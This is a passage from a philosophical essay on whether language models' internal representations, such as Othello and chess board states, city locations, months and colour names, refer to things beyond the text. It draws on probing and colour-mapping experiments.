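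Later moves can reveal the mistake. If the record next has this knight moving to e5, it must have been on f3, because a knight cannot get from h3 to e5 in one move. Researchers could insert such errors into records and check whether the model's encoded board still shows a knight on h3 after the later move or is corrected. Correction would be some evidence that the features track the game behind the record. It would not be conclusive, because a model could also learn which mistakes are common in records. Synthetic Othello does not allow even this test, because there is no separate game to record incorrectly.

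The moves and rules determine the position but not the players' skill. A master might play badly on purpose, and a model's estimate of the master's skill would then be wrong even if it was a sensible inference from the moves. Skill is therefore the better candidate for content about something beyond the transcript, even though models can encode the board much more precisely.

### Places, dates and colours

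Othello shows that training on sequences of symbols can produce a structure that a model uses and that can be judged correct or incorrect by more than whether the next token was right. A general argument that text-trained models can only memorise sequences therefore fails. But the result doesn't show that language models' maps or colour spaces work the same way. Beckmann and Queloz warn that Othello is a closed system with 64 squares and perfect information, unlike the open-ended, noisy world beyond it. Freeborn says that whether language models understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world are separate questions that need different evidence.

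The vector for "Warsaw" has a causal history that leads back to a real city, which the synthetic board features lack. But there is much less evidence that models use the map-like arrangement of cities than that they use board states. Text can also be wrong about a city in ways that a synthetic transcript can't be wrong about its position, so for cities we have to ask whether the vectors follow the facts or people's descriptions.

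Months are closer to Othello, because a convention determines which month comes six months after August, and a model can be right or wrong about it without tracking any physical object. The year Galileo died is more like the location of Warsaw, since a model can't work out either from a rule.

Patel and Pavlick ran an experiment with colours that is much like the card game. In one version of their test with screen codes, the model had to name colours from a part of the spectrum that its examples did not cover. Yetman reports that the right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 36 per cent when Patel and Pavlick systematically changed which name went with which code but kept the relations among the colours, and 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairs at random. The model could evidently apply the same structure to a different pairing,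 so the structure alone didn't tie each name to its usual colour.

Ordinary text narrows down the possible pairings between features and things in the world much more than game transcripts do. It connects "red" with blood and heat, and "Warsaw" with the Vistula, railway timetables and the weather. Another domain would have to match all of these connections at once to fit the text as well. We can always construct such a domain by inventing its relations, but there is no obvious natural one, whereas a pack of 64 cards fits Othello transcripts perfectly.
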